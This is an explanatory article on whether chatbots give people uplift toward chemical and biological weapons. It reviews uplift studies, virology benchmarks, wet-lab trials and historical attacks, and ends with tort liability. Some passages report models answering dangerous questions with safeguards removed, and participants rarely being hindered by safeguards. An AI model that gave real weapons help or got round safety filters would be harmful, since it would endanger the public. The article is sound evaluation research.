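# Do chatbots help people make weapons, and who is liable if they do?

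## What is uplift, and what lies between an answer and a weapon?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions in ordinary language on almost any subject, including biology and chemistry. Much of that knowledge is dual use, meaning that it has both beneficial and harmful uses. What helps a vaccine researcher may also help someone who wants to start an outbreak. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, therefore test for such misuse before release. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several of them added safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out that their new models would meaningfully help novices (people with little or no training in laboratory biology) to develop biological weapons.

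Two questions depend on a comparison that researchers call uplift. The first is the factual question of whether chatbots make mass harm materially easier, and the second is the legal question of whether a developer must pay when they do.

### Uplift and its baseline

Uplift is how much more a person can do with a chatbot than with the other resources they would have had, usually the internet. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, write it as a ratio:

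U = performance of people with the AI ÷ performance of people without it

A value of 1 means that the AI added nothing, and a value of 5 means that people did five times as well with it. The group without the AI can still use search engines and reference works, since a real attacker would have them too. If that group scores zero, the ratio becomes infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat that result as a warning because people who could not do the task without the AI can now do it. The ratio's weakness is that it hides scale. Going from one chance in a million to five in a million gives the same 5 as going from 10% to 50%.

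By this definition, an alarming answer is weak evidence of uplift. If a chatbot gives an accurate paragraph about a dangerous pathogen, but the person would have found the same paragraph in a textbook within ten minutes, the chatbot has saved them only ten minutes. A chatbot may also provide real uplift without writing anything alarming, by explaining ordinary laboratory technique to someone who would otherwise have given up. Red teaming, in which testers try to draw harmful output from a model, mostly misses this distinction. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that the exercise tends to stop once the harmful text appears, before anyone learns what a person could do with it.

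In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, a study by Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had people with minimal technical training write attack plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios. Some had only a search engine, and others had a model that Amazon had not yet released. Specialists then scored the plans without knowing which group had written them. Although the model's instructions were sometimes rated as equal to an expert's, the study confirmed material uplift only in the radiological scenarios. Epoch AI points out a similar limit to biology exams in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. A model that does badly on them probably adds little danger, but a high score doesn't settle whether a model is dangerous.

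The uplift a study measures therefore depends on what people working "without" AI are allowed to use. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who run uplift studies and found that some give the comparison group basic internet search, while others allow human experts or different software. As AI spreads into everyday tools, a comparison group with no AI also becomes less realistic. The word *uplift* usually describes a change in what people can do, but *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that OpenAI has used it for the difference between one model version and the next.

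The choice of baseline can determine whether a model appears to provide uplift. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) assesses Beam, an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and alter outside the developer's control. The company rates Beam's effect on biological weapons risk as "Limited", meaning that it does not materially expand the threat relative to comparable open-weight models. On a molecular biology test, Beam scored 48.5%, well above a 33% reference mark for human experts, but ranked eighth of thirteen models. The rating does not measure how much Beam would help someone who otherwise had only a search engine.

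There is a decent argument for comparing a new model with what already exists. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) argued early on that without this comparison, critics blame a model for harm that people could do anyway. But small increases in risk can accumulate. If, hypothetically, ten models in a row each added 5% to the risk left by the one before, every release would look harmless, yet the total risk would rise by 63%. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario and recommends fixing a tolerable level of risk first. Comparing a model with existing ones is useful for deciding whether holding it back would do any good. The internet is the better baseline for the broader question of whether chatbots have changed what ill-intentioned people can do.

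### Four stages, and what each one needs

An attacker has to plan, acquire materials and equipment, produce the weapon and deliver it. Planning depends mostly on information, which is what a chatbot supplies most readily. Acquisition depends on money, legal controls and the checks that suppliers make. Advice may help at the margin, but it can't replace the materials and equipment themselves. Delivery involves all of these needs, and the attacker must also stay unnoticed.

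Production relies most heavily on tacit knowledge, which is practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions do not fully convey. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) distinguish several kinds. Some is expert judgment that a person could write down but seldom does, some is muscle memory, and some is spread across a team whose members know different things. They also rank laboratory skills by how long they take to learn, from simple manual techniques (days, with supervision) to diagnosing a failure that no manual describes (years). How much protection the need for tacit knowledge provides is disputed, and they think people overrate it.

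An improved written plan does not necessarily lead to a better result in the laboratory, because lab work also depends on tacit knowledge. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) therefore distinguishes knowledge-based uplift from "real uplift", a gain in what an unskilled person can physically do in a working laboratory.

No single stage of making a weapon stops everyone. Righetti (2025) interviewed biology and biosecurity experts for *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, and many of them described overlapping layers of difficulty, each with holes. If they are right, help with two stages can raise the danger by more than the sum of the separate effects.

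### A rich cult and a trained insider

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo ran the most extensive biological weapons programme of any non-state group known so far. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes the programme, drawing on interviews with cult members from an earlier study, *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012). By 1995 the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan. It spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons, and the head of its biological work had done doctoral studies in virology. From 1990 the cult released what it believed were biological agents in and around Tokyo several times. As far as anyone knows, the material harmed nobody, including members who accidentally exposed themselves.

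Bleek thinks the failure had more than one sufficient cause. The cult probably never had an agent capable of doing harm, and if it had, it would very likely have failed to grow or spread it. He emphasises the lack of tacit knowledge, as the head of the programme had studied viruses and had no practical feel for bacteria. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led the interviews, thought a suitably trained person could follow a recipe in chemistry, but said that biology takes "a hands-on feel", in remarks reported in GSN's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). The cult's own record fits this contrast, as its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo underground in March 1995 killed thirteen people and injured more than 5,500, according to Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*.

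It is unclear how far this case generalises, because Bleek blames bungling about as much as the inherent difficulty of the work, and warns that a later group might be less inept. Aum had a partly trained scientist and plenty of money and still failed, so it seems to have lacked more than information. But a competent adviser who was always available, which is roughly what a good chatbot offers, might have caught some of its mistakes.

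In the other case, someone posted letters containing anthrax bacteria to American news organisations and members of Congress in September and October 2001. Twenty-two people became infected and five died, according to the Expert Behavioral Analysis Panel's *The Amerithrax Case*. The Justice Department concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's institute for infectious diseases, had acted alone. He died in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the conclusion. If it is right, one insider who already had the training, the laboratory and the materials did what Aum could not, years before today's chatbots existed.

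### Attempts times success

Two numbers determine how many attacks to expect:

expected successful attacks = number of people who try × chance that each succeeds

The figures below are invented, and serve only to show how the formula behaves.

| Invented case | People who try in a year | Chance that each succeeds | Expected successful attacks a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 20 | 1% | 0.20 |
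| Chatbot raises the chance 1.4-fold | 20 | 1.4% | 0.28 |
| Chatbot also doubles the number who try | 40 | 1.4% | 0.56 |

In the first row, one attack succeeds every five years on average. If the chance of success rises 1.4-fold, the gap shortens to about three and a half years. If the number of attempts also doubles, the gap falls below two years.

The chance of success is itself the product of the chances of completing each stage. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of getting through planning, then 50% for acquisition, 10% for production and 40% for delivery, each assuming the previous stage succeeded. Multiplying these gives the 1% in the table. By helping with planning alone, a chatbot could at most double the total to 2%, which would require making planning certain to succeed. To get the 1.4-fold rise from production alone, it would have to raise the 10% to 14%. If the chance of success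 at any stage is zero, the total stays at zero however much the chatbot helps with the others.

Uplift studies measure the chance of success, or some part of it. They provide almost no evidence about how many people would try, because their participants are volunteers with no wish to hurt anyone. Yet that number could well change. Righetti notes that experts commonly attribute the rarity of bioterrorism to its difficulty, which deters people from trying and defeats those who do; if the work comes to look feasible, more may start. The newcomers may be less able, which would partly offset the increase. If the extra twenty people in the invented example had only half the others' chance of success, the expected figure would be 0.42 instead of 0.56.

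Righetti put his own estimates into a longer version of this formula. He considers attackers working alone or in groups of up to five. If a future AI coached them in both laboratory work and planning, and nobody added further safeguards, he estimates that the yearly probability of such people causing an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to about 1%. Part of the rise comes from his assumption that people without a doctorate in laboratory biology would make twice as many attempts. The estimate for the AI scenario is very uncertain, with a 90% range of 0.15% to 13%. The low end of that range is no higher than his central estimate without such an AI. The exercise is more useful for showing which assumptions matter than for its final number.

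### Novices, scientists and states

How much a chatbot helps depends as much on who is using it as on what it answers. Novices outnumber trained scientists and have the most room to improve, because they start with a very low chance of success while trained scientists start much closer to succeeding. In Righetti's scenario, the share of people able to make a virus in a laboratory rises from 1% to 11% among science and engineering graduates, and from 20% to 40% among people with a doctorate in laboratory biology. The graduates' share grows elevenfold while the specialists' doubles, but the specialists gain twice as many percentage points and remain the more capable group.

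Chatbots' uplift to experts matters too. The forum post *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* (2026) argues that trained people run into the kind of bottleneck a chatbot is well suited to relieve. Their uplift is hard to measure because experts differ so much from one another, so the post suggests having each expert do matched tasks with and without the AI and comparing that person's results.

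Studies also draw the lower boundary in different places. Gupta and colleagues required their biology participants to have passed at least one relevant college-level course and excluded anyone who had completed a degree in the field. When Anthropic, which makes Claude, tightened its safeguards for the model Claude Opus 4, it said it was worried about uplift to people with "basic STEM backgrounds" (some education in science, technology, engineering or mathematics). A result for one of these groups may not hold for complete beginners.

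Righetti cites estimates that Iraq spent about $80 million on its biological weapons programme and the Soviet Union $35 billion. A government with that much to spend can hire specialists, build laboratories and obtain materials, so a general-purpose chatbot probably gives it little that it lacks, though it might speed up some of the work. Righetti leaves states out of his model and says they need a separate analysis.

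### The minimum of law

If a chatbot did contribute to an attack, the injured and the bereaved would look first to tort law, which lets people sue for compensation when a civil wrong injures them. Most tort claims require the claimant to prove fault, meaning that the defendant was careless or intended harm. One element of negligence, the usual claim for carelessness, is whether the harm would have happened anyway, which is close to the question of uplift. Strict liability does not require proof of carelessness, but it applies only in particular situations, such as injuries from certain defective products.

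In a criminal case, by contrast, the state brings the charge, must prove it beyond reasonable doubt, and seeks punishment, which can include prison. Prosecutors would probably have charged Ivins with using a weapon of mass destruction had he lived, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. closes case on anthrax letters*. A regulatory penalty is usually a fine for breaking a statutory rule, and it may be due even if nobody was harmed. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, for example, require public reporting of safety evaluations, as Paskov and colleagues note. A developer that met every reporting duty could still lose a civil suit after an attack.

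## Do chatbots bring beginners to expert level on paper?

Because planning an attack depends mostly on information, researchers can test much of it with written questions. A written test measures whether a person or a model can solve a problem that someone else has already identified and described. It doesn't test whether that person could obtain the materials, do the work by hand, or notice that an experiment had gone wrong.

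Many of these tests have also become too easy to show differences between models. Epoch AI found that models scored close to perfect on most public multiple-choice tests for biological risk, after mostly scoring below human experts in early 2023. The Virology Capabilities Test was an exception at the time of that finding.

### A test that virologists find hard

SecureBio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics, built this test to measure how well chatbots give the kind of advice a virologist would normally ask a colleague for. According to its paper *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory experience. Other experts then reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it, and SecureBio dropped any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, most with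 an image. Each describes an experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next.

To get a human baseline, SecureBio gave each expert only questions in their stated specialties. Even so, the experts averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test in 2025, and it beat 94% of the experts on the questions each had answered. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had already overtaken the median expert in February 2024.

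The experts' low score is largely because of the format. In the multiple-choice version, a test-taker has to pick out every correct statement from a list of four to ten, and gets nothing for a partly correct selection. If every question had six statements and each judgment were independent, someone who judged 78% of statements correctly would get about 22% of the questions right (0.78⁶), and someone who judged 87% correctly would get about 43%. A model can therefore score twice as high as an expert without knowing twice as much.

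The answer key also records what a few virologists agreed on, and individual experts were worse at identifying that consensus than SecureBio had expected. SecureBio's explanation is that a model has learned from the scattered writing of hundreds of specialists, so it reproduces their common view better than any one of them. In a few cases, several models consistently gave answers that differed from the key, and it isn't obvious which answers were right.

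Scores have kept rising. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% when SecureBio tested it in April 2026, higher than every expert who had taken the test. Gemini 3.1 Pro had also outscored every expert. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 54% that summer, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

None of these results measures how dangerous a model is. The virology test covers routine research techniques, and SecureBio left out material it considered too hazardous.

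### What beginners got out of the models

A beginner may get much less out of a model than the model's own test score suggests. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) had novices work through eight sets of biology tasks on a computer, either with several leading chatbots or with the internet alone. Ten people, with degrees in subjects such as English, film and psychology, took the question-and-answer tests. They alternated between working with and without chatbots, so each person served as their own comparison. Another 47 people, with technical backgrounds and programming skills, did the coding tasks and a long virology problem, mostly one task each. The time limit was 90 minutes per question on the shorter tests and 13 hours for the long problem.

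Novices with chatbots did better than the internet-only group on seven of the eight sets. Zhang and colleagues describe them as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). That figure is a ratio of odds, where odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Adjusted accuracy was about 5% with the internet only and just over 17% with chatbots, so the uplift ratio as defined earlier is closer to 3.5.

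Four of the sets had expert scores for comparison, and novices with chatbots outscored the experts on three. On the Virology Capabilities Test, they scored 27.7%, against 5.1% for novices without chatbots and 22.2% for experts. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which SecureBio modelled on the virology test, they scored 41.3%, against 10.4% for novices without chatbots and 31.0% for experts. Experts did better on a test of general molecular biology, scoring 32.5% against 25.3% for novices with chatbots.

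On some hard tests, beginners with chatbots reach expert level on paper, but the comparison favours them. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use chatbots, while the novices had longer, in some cases at least three times as long. Reaching expert level also did not require a high score, since novices with chatbots still got nearly three quarters of the virology questions wrong. Ten people is also a small group to generalise from, especially as some participants had experience of testing or prompting language models.

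The novices were also poor judges of their own answers. Those who said they were 100% confident averaged only about 45% accuracy with chatbots and roughly 35% without them. Being unable to tell good advice from bad is a much bigger problem for a beginner in a long procedure than on a test, because one wrong step can ruin everything after it.

On the long virology problem, the chatbots made no clear difference. People without them averaged 58.2% and people with them averaged 53.4%. Both groups had received the key scientific paper at the start, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this left participants needing only to read the paper, not find it. If they are right, chatbots help on other problems partly by leading people quickly to the right source. The result is shaky, though, because the organisers accidentally left out part of the instructions and only about fifteen people attempted the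 problem.

Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with chatbots gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards, and conclude that the safeguards hardly hindered them. The figure is based on participants' written comments, and many of the questions were about ordinary laboratory methods that a model might reasonably explain to anyone.

### When the chatbot does better alone

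On most of the tests, the best model working alone outscored the novices who had models to help them. It scored 49.2% on the molecular biology test, compared with 25.3% for the novices. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology research, it scored 60.5% and the novices scored 42.2%. A novice who had pasted each question into the best model and copied out the answer would have done better than the typical participant.

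These people were held back partly by how they used the chatbots. Most (83.1%) tried to check the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing different models' answers. Checking is sensible, but someone who knows little biology may end up rejecting a correct answer. People who deferred more to the models tended to score higher on the test.

This suggests that the measured uplift understates what the same models could have given a more skilled user. Uplift could therefore grow even if the models don't improve, as people learn which one to ask and when to trust it. That skill is easy to learn for a written test, where it is mostly copying.

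Beginners would find it harder to reach expert level in a real project. The tests supply well-posed questions with lists of possible answers, whereas an attacker would have to recognise that something is wrong and describe it accurately. An attacker who defers to a model also accepts its mistakes, and o3 got more than half of the virology questions wrong. The tests probably exaggerate how far a person could get by following a chatbot's advice, even though they understate its knowledge.

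The opposite happened on Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test across many subjects, where novices with chatbots scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that going back and forth with a model helps on open-ended questions. But the researchers cut data collection short because a few participants had found the exam's questions online, so I would not rely on this result.

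### Two null results from 2024

Earlier studies had found much less. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, ran an exercise for the research institute RAND in which twelve teams of three played attackers planning a biological attack. Four teams had only the internet, and eight also had one of two chatbots from the summer of 2023. Each team had seven weeks, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on the plan. Specialists in biology and security then rated the plans from 1 to 9 for feasibility, and the researchers combined the two ratings:

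viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)

This formula penalises lopsided plans. One team scored 4.5 for operations but only 1.25 for biology, which gave it a viability of 2.37.

Teams with a chatbot averaged 3.30, and teams without one averaged 3.52. If chatbots had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time (p = 0.64). No plan scored in the range that the judges considered satisfactory. But twelve teams are too few for a precise estimate. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the result is compatible with anything from chatbots lowering the average score by about 1.2 points to raising it by about 0.8.

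Results from three extra teams suggested that the people mattered more than the chatbot. Two of the teams had little experience of either biology or language models, and they came last and third from last among the fifteen, even with a chatbot. The third team, made up of experienced chatbot users without a biology background, scored highest. But fewer judges rated that team, and Mouton and colleagues attribute its success mainly to careful reading of published research.

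*Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (OpenAI, 2024) describes a larger trial with GPT-4. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, had GPT-4 as well as the internet, and the rest had only the internet. Everyone answered five questions covering the process from idea to release, and expert graders marked the answers without knowing who had used the model. On a 10-point scale for accuracy, biologists with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher. The two gains are not directly comparable, because only the biologists had a version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions without refusing.

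Neither gain was statistically significant by the threshold OpenAI used. It chose a stricter threshold because, when researchers make many comparisons, some will look significant by luck. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had assessed only total accuracy. With 25 people in each arm, the trial could detect only very large effects. OpenAI also warns that in this field, missing a danger may be far worse than raising a false alarm.

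These null results apply to the models of 2023 and do not contradict the 2026 findings. Better models probably explain part of the change, but the tasks changed too. RAND's judges rated whole plans, and OpenAI's participants spent about three hours in total on five tasks, whereas Zhang and colleagues mostly marked separate questions and allowed much more time for each.

### How much of the early critique still holds

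*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed this early work and concluded that the evidence did not support the popular alarm. It pointed out that a 2023 exercise by Soice and colleagues, in which small groups of students questioned chatbots about pandemics, had no comparison group using only the internet. Other studies were small, and Anthropic had reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 without saying how many people took part. Gryphon Scientific, a contractor, was involved in three of the four studies the paper compared.

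The 2026 study addresses some of these problems. It includes an internet-only comparison, gives confidence intervals and scores for separate tests, and describes its own flaws. Sample size is still a concern, since OpenAI's trial had ten times as many participants as the 2026 question-and-answer tests. So is dependence on one organisation, though in a different form. SecureBio created at least five of the eight task sets, and several of its staff are among the study's authors. The results may still be right, but a replication using another group's questions would be useful.

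Peppin and colleagues' reassurance about the models of 2024 rested on weak evidence. They criticised the studies for being small, yet relied on the same studies' failure to find an effect, which a small trial can easily miss. The 2026 results have since superseded their conclusion on the narrower question of whether chatbots improve a novice's answers beyond what the internet offers.

Their main objection, which is harder to answer, is that information is only one step between plan and attack, and they knew of no experiment connecting better information to success in the later steps. OpenAI's trial gave them some support, as its researchers found that a quick internet search already turned up detailed guidance, yet bioterrorism remained rare. They recommended studying all the steps and paying more attention to AI tools built specifically for biology. Zhang and colleagues tested general chatbots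 on digital tasks, and they call the effect in a physical laboratory an urgent open question. The research group Active Site studied that question in a separate trial, with novices doing laboratory work.

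## Do chatbots help beginners succeed in a laboratory?

Most of the public evidence on whether chatbots help beginners with practical biology comes from one laboratory trial. Active Site, a non-profit that measures what AI can do in biology, ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes its methods and results.

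### The Active Site trial

The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Half came from the biological sciences, so many already knew some biology. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to use chatbots as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone had four hours of training on chatbots. They then worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

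The chatbot group could use all the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. The models ran without classifiers, which are separate programs that screen requests and answers and block any that appear dangerous. The results therefore reflect how much the models could help a novice, who might have met more refusals when using the public versions. For the internet group, Active Site blocked chatbots and the AI summaries in search engines. Four of the 76 people in this group reported occasionally using AI tools anyway, but excluding them didn't change the conclusions.

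Five tasks represented the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells over several generations (cell culture), joining pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus that cannot reproduce by itself. The other two were a warm-up in measuring tiny volumes of liquid and an exercise in measuring genetic material. Participants received goals but no instructions. They had to find their own methods and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items, and they could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

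Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that four people with chatbots (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) completed all three core tasks, the main measure of success. If chatbots made no difference, a result at least this favourable to them would occur by chance about 76% of the time (P = 0.759). The paper also gives success rates for the separate tasks.

| Task | Internet and chatbots | Internet only |
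|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

Chatbot users did better on four of the five tasks. The largest gap was in cell culture, where 68.8% of them succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group. That gap was just short of statistical significance at the usual 0.05 threshold (P = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider and statistically significant (79.7% against 62.5%, P = 0.025), but that comparison drops 25 people, and Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing several tasks. Chatbot users also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner and in fewer attempts, so the models probably helped with it.

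Two details of the trial could raise doubts about its independence. One of its funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by frontier developers. The Forum had a representative on the trial's advisory board but no authority over the design. Active Site also lowered the threshold for success in virus production after the trial ended, to match what its own staff could achieve with the materials supplied. The people analysing the data did not yet know who had been in which group, so the change is unlikely to have favoured either group.

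### What nine successes can show

Only nine people completed the core tasks, so chance could have reversed the main result. If two more chatbot users had finished, their group would have had the higher completion rate, at 7.8%. Active Site had planned for much higher rates, assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the chatbot group would finish. About 75 people per group would normally be enough to detect a gap of that size.

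At the observed completion rates, the trial had little chance of detecting a moderate effect. If chatbots doubled the odds of finishing, raising a novice's chance from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would detect the effect only about 36% of the time. Even if they tripled the odds, raising the chance to about 17%, roughly one trial in four would miss the effect. The chatbot group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The main result is therefore compatible with chatbots cutting a novice's chance of finishing by three quarters or more than doubling it.

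To get a more precise estimate, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences in task difficulty and personal ability. They estimated that chatbots make success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely. The 95% credible interval, which has a 95% probability of containing the true value if the model is right, runs from 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability that chatbots help at all is 85.5%. Hong and colleagues added this analysis after the fact because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. It is still the best available estimate of the uplift from mid-2025 models, and it suggests that a very large effect on novices is unlikely.

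The chatbot group also got further through the tasks. Hong and colleagues divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, and the chatbot group had a higher completion rate on every step except the last one in molecular cloning. These results aren't independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so a group that starts well will tend to stay ahead. But they suggest that chatbots helped people get started. An attacker who had more than eight weeks and got further with a chatbot's help might eventually finish.

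The averages may also hide differences between people. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, so anyone who managed both virus production and cloning had completed all three core tasks. If success at virus production and cloning had been unrelated, about 3% of the chatbot group and 2% of the internet group would have managed both. The actual figures were about twice as high in the chatbot group and three times as high in the internet group, which suggests that the same few capable people tended to succeed at everything. An average over 153 students is a poor guide to how much a chatbot would help someone like that. Hong and colleagues found no sign that chatbots gave more help to people with better reasoning scores, but only cell culture had enough successes for them to check this.

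### What forecasters had expected

Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecast was 12% success with the internet alone and 27% with chatbots. The virologists were the least accurate, with medians of 30% and 40%. The superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, were the most accurate, with medians of 8% and 16%, but they too overestimated how much chatbots would help.

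The trial showed that the work was harder for beginners than most experts had thought, but it measured how much chatbots help far less precisely. By a rough calculation, four successes out of 77 are compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from 2% to 13%, so the forecast of 27% was almost certainly too high. The forecasters also expected chatbots to multiply the success rate by about 2.25 (27% ÷ 12%), and that ratio is still inside the trial's confidence interval.

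After learning the results, 65 of the forecasters answered a second survey. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. These estimates include laboratory accidents as well as attacks. When asked to imagine a later trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with chatbots and 5% without, the forecasters gave a median estimate of 0.7%.

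### Why the chatbot users failed

Novices may have had low success rates because they lacked the practical skill to carry out good advice, or because the advice was bad. Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and their colleagues at SecureBio and RAND tried to separate these explanations for molecular cloning in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026). They reviewed the participants' chatbot conversations and laboratory notebooks.

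Before doing any cloning by hand, participants had to choose a design, which they could do entirely on a computer. Of the 77 people in the chatbot group, 60 requested materials and only 12 went on to succeed. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people had used a workable design in their last attempt. The original analysis had counted 56 as requesting the right materials, which suggested that most people had a good plan and then failed at the lab work. But many had requested several options, only some of them correct, and the notebooks showed that they often went on to use the wrong ones.

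The success rate at the hands-on step therefore depends on which group of people goes in the denominator:

as first assumed: 12 ÷ 56 = 21%

after the recount: 12 ÷ 29 = 41%

Of the 48 people who requested materials but did not succeed, 31 had an unworkable design and 17 had a workable one. If all 60 had used a workable design and succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12. That would be 32% of the whole chatbot group, compared with the 18% who succeeded in the internet group. This estimate is generous, because people who found a workable design were probably better at lab work too. Rodriguez and colleagues say that the success rate "could be as high as" 41%, because nobody can know how the others would have done with a workable design.

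Wrong advice thus explains part of the failure, so the trial is weaker evidence than it first appeared that a lack of practical skill holds beginners back. Other evidence also suggests that the models of the time were bad at this kind of design. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, found in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that models could retrieve the right DNA sequences from databases but struggled to complete a whole design.

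However, the recount covers only one of the three core tasks, and success in virus production was just as rare. Some unworkable designs may also have come from participants who described the problem badly or ignored a correct answer. By the original count, the internet group chose the right materials about as often as the chatbot group, so the models' mistakes may have kept chatbot users from gaining an advantage without leaving them worse off.

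The way participants used the chatbots may also have held them back. They sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model work out what had gone wrong. Hong and colleagues found no link between heavier use and success in cell culture, which is evidence against the idea that people just needed to ask more. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot. Between weeks two and eight, chatbot users lost some confidence in the models, while the internet group became more convinced that a chatbot would have helped them.

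Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes in the transcripts. The 2026 models also cope much better than the older ones with badly written questions, which matters a great deal for beginners. The researchers conclude that a new trial could find greater uplift. That is plausible, at least for cloning, where better advice would remove an obstacle that stopped about half of those who tried. But it is a prediction based on the quality of the models' answers, and novices would still have to do the laboratory work. Of the 29 people who already had a workable design, 17 failed.

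### Ten people at Los Alamos

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a much smaller study, using an earlier model, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government laboratory. The researchers recruited ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory and asked them to make harmless bacteria produce a particular protein, a job of about three days. All ten could use the internet, and five of them could also use ChatGPT's o1 model.

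Three of the five people with ChatGPT finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If the chatbot made no difference, a lead at least that large would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, four people with ChatGPT and three without it had finished. A chemical test then confirmed the protein in samples from three people with ChatGPT and two without it.

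The staff also helped anyone who got stuck, so the study did not measure what a novice could do alone. This help probably raised the success rate of both groups. The Los Alamos team concluded that the task was too easy to show much uplift, because most people could finish it without AI. Active Site's core tasks were so hard that hardly anyone finished them. Uplift is easiest to detect when few people succeed without the AI and many could succeed with it, but it is hard to find such a task before running the trial.

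The Los Alamos team learned more from watching people work. In early sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice, and its instructions often included pressing a red button on equipment that had no red button. A beginner could lose a lot of time looking for the button, though an expert would have ignored the instruction. The o1 model seemed to fix this error, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down.

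### How strong a barrier is tacit knowledge?

These trials bear on an older argument about tacit knowledge, which scholars of past weapons programmes have tended to see as a strong barrier. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons*, for example, stresses the unwritten "tricks of the trade" that make a difficult procedure work. On this view, the crucial knowledge belongs to experienced people and to teams that have worked together, so neither an outsider nor a chatbot can get it from documents. Aum Shinrikyo's failure with bacteria, despite its money and trained virologist, fits this account well.

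Jia and colleagues, writing for SecureBio in October 2026, reply that this argument treats very different abilities as one barrier. They accept that expert judgment is an obstacle for novices, but consider basic laboratory skills less of one. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and about 7,500 students a year enter iGEM, an international competition in engineering biological systems. Jia and colleagues argue that people can learn basic skills within weeks from widely available material, and that many procedures tolerate a fair amount of error. In their view, the simplest route to misuse requires only these skills.

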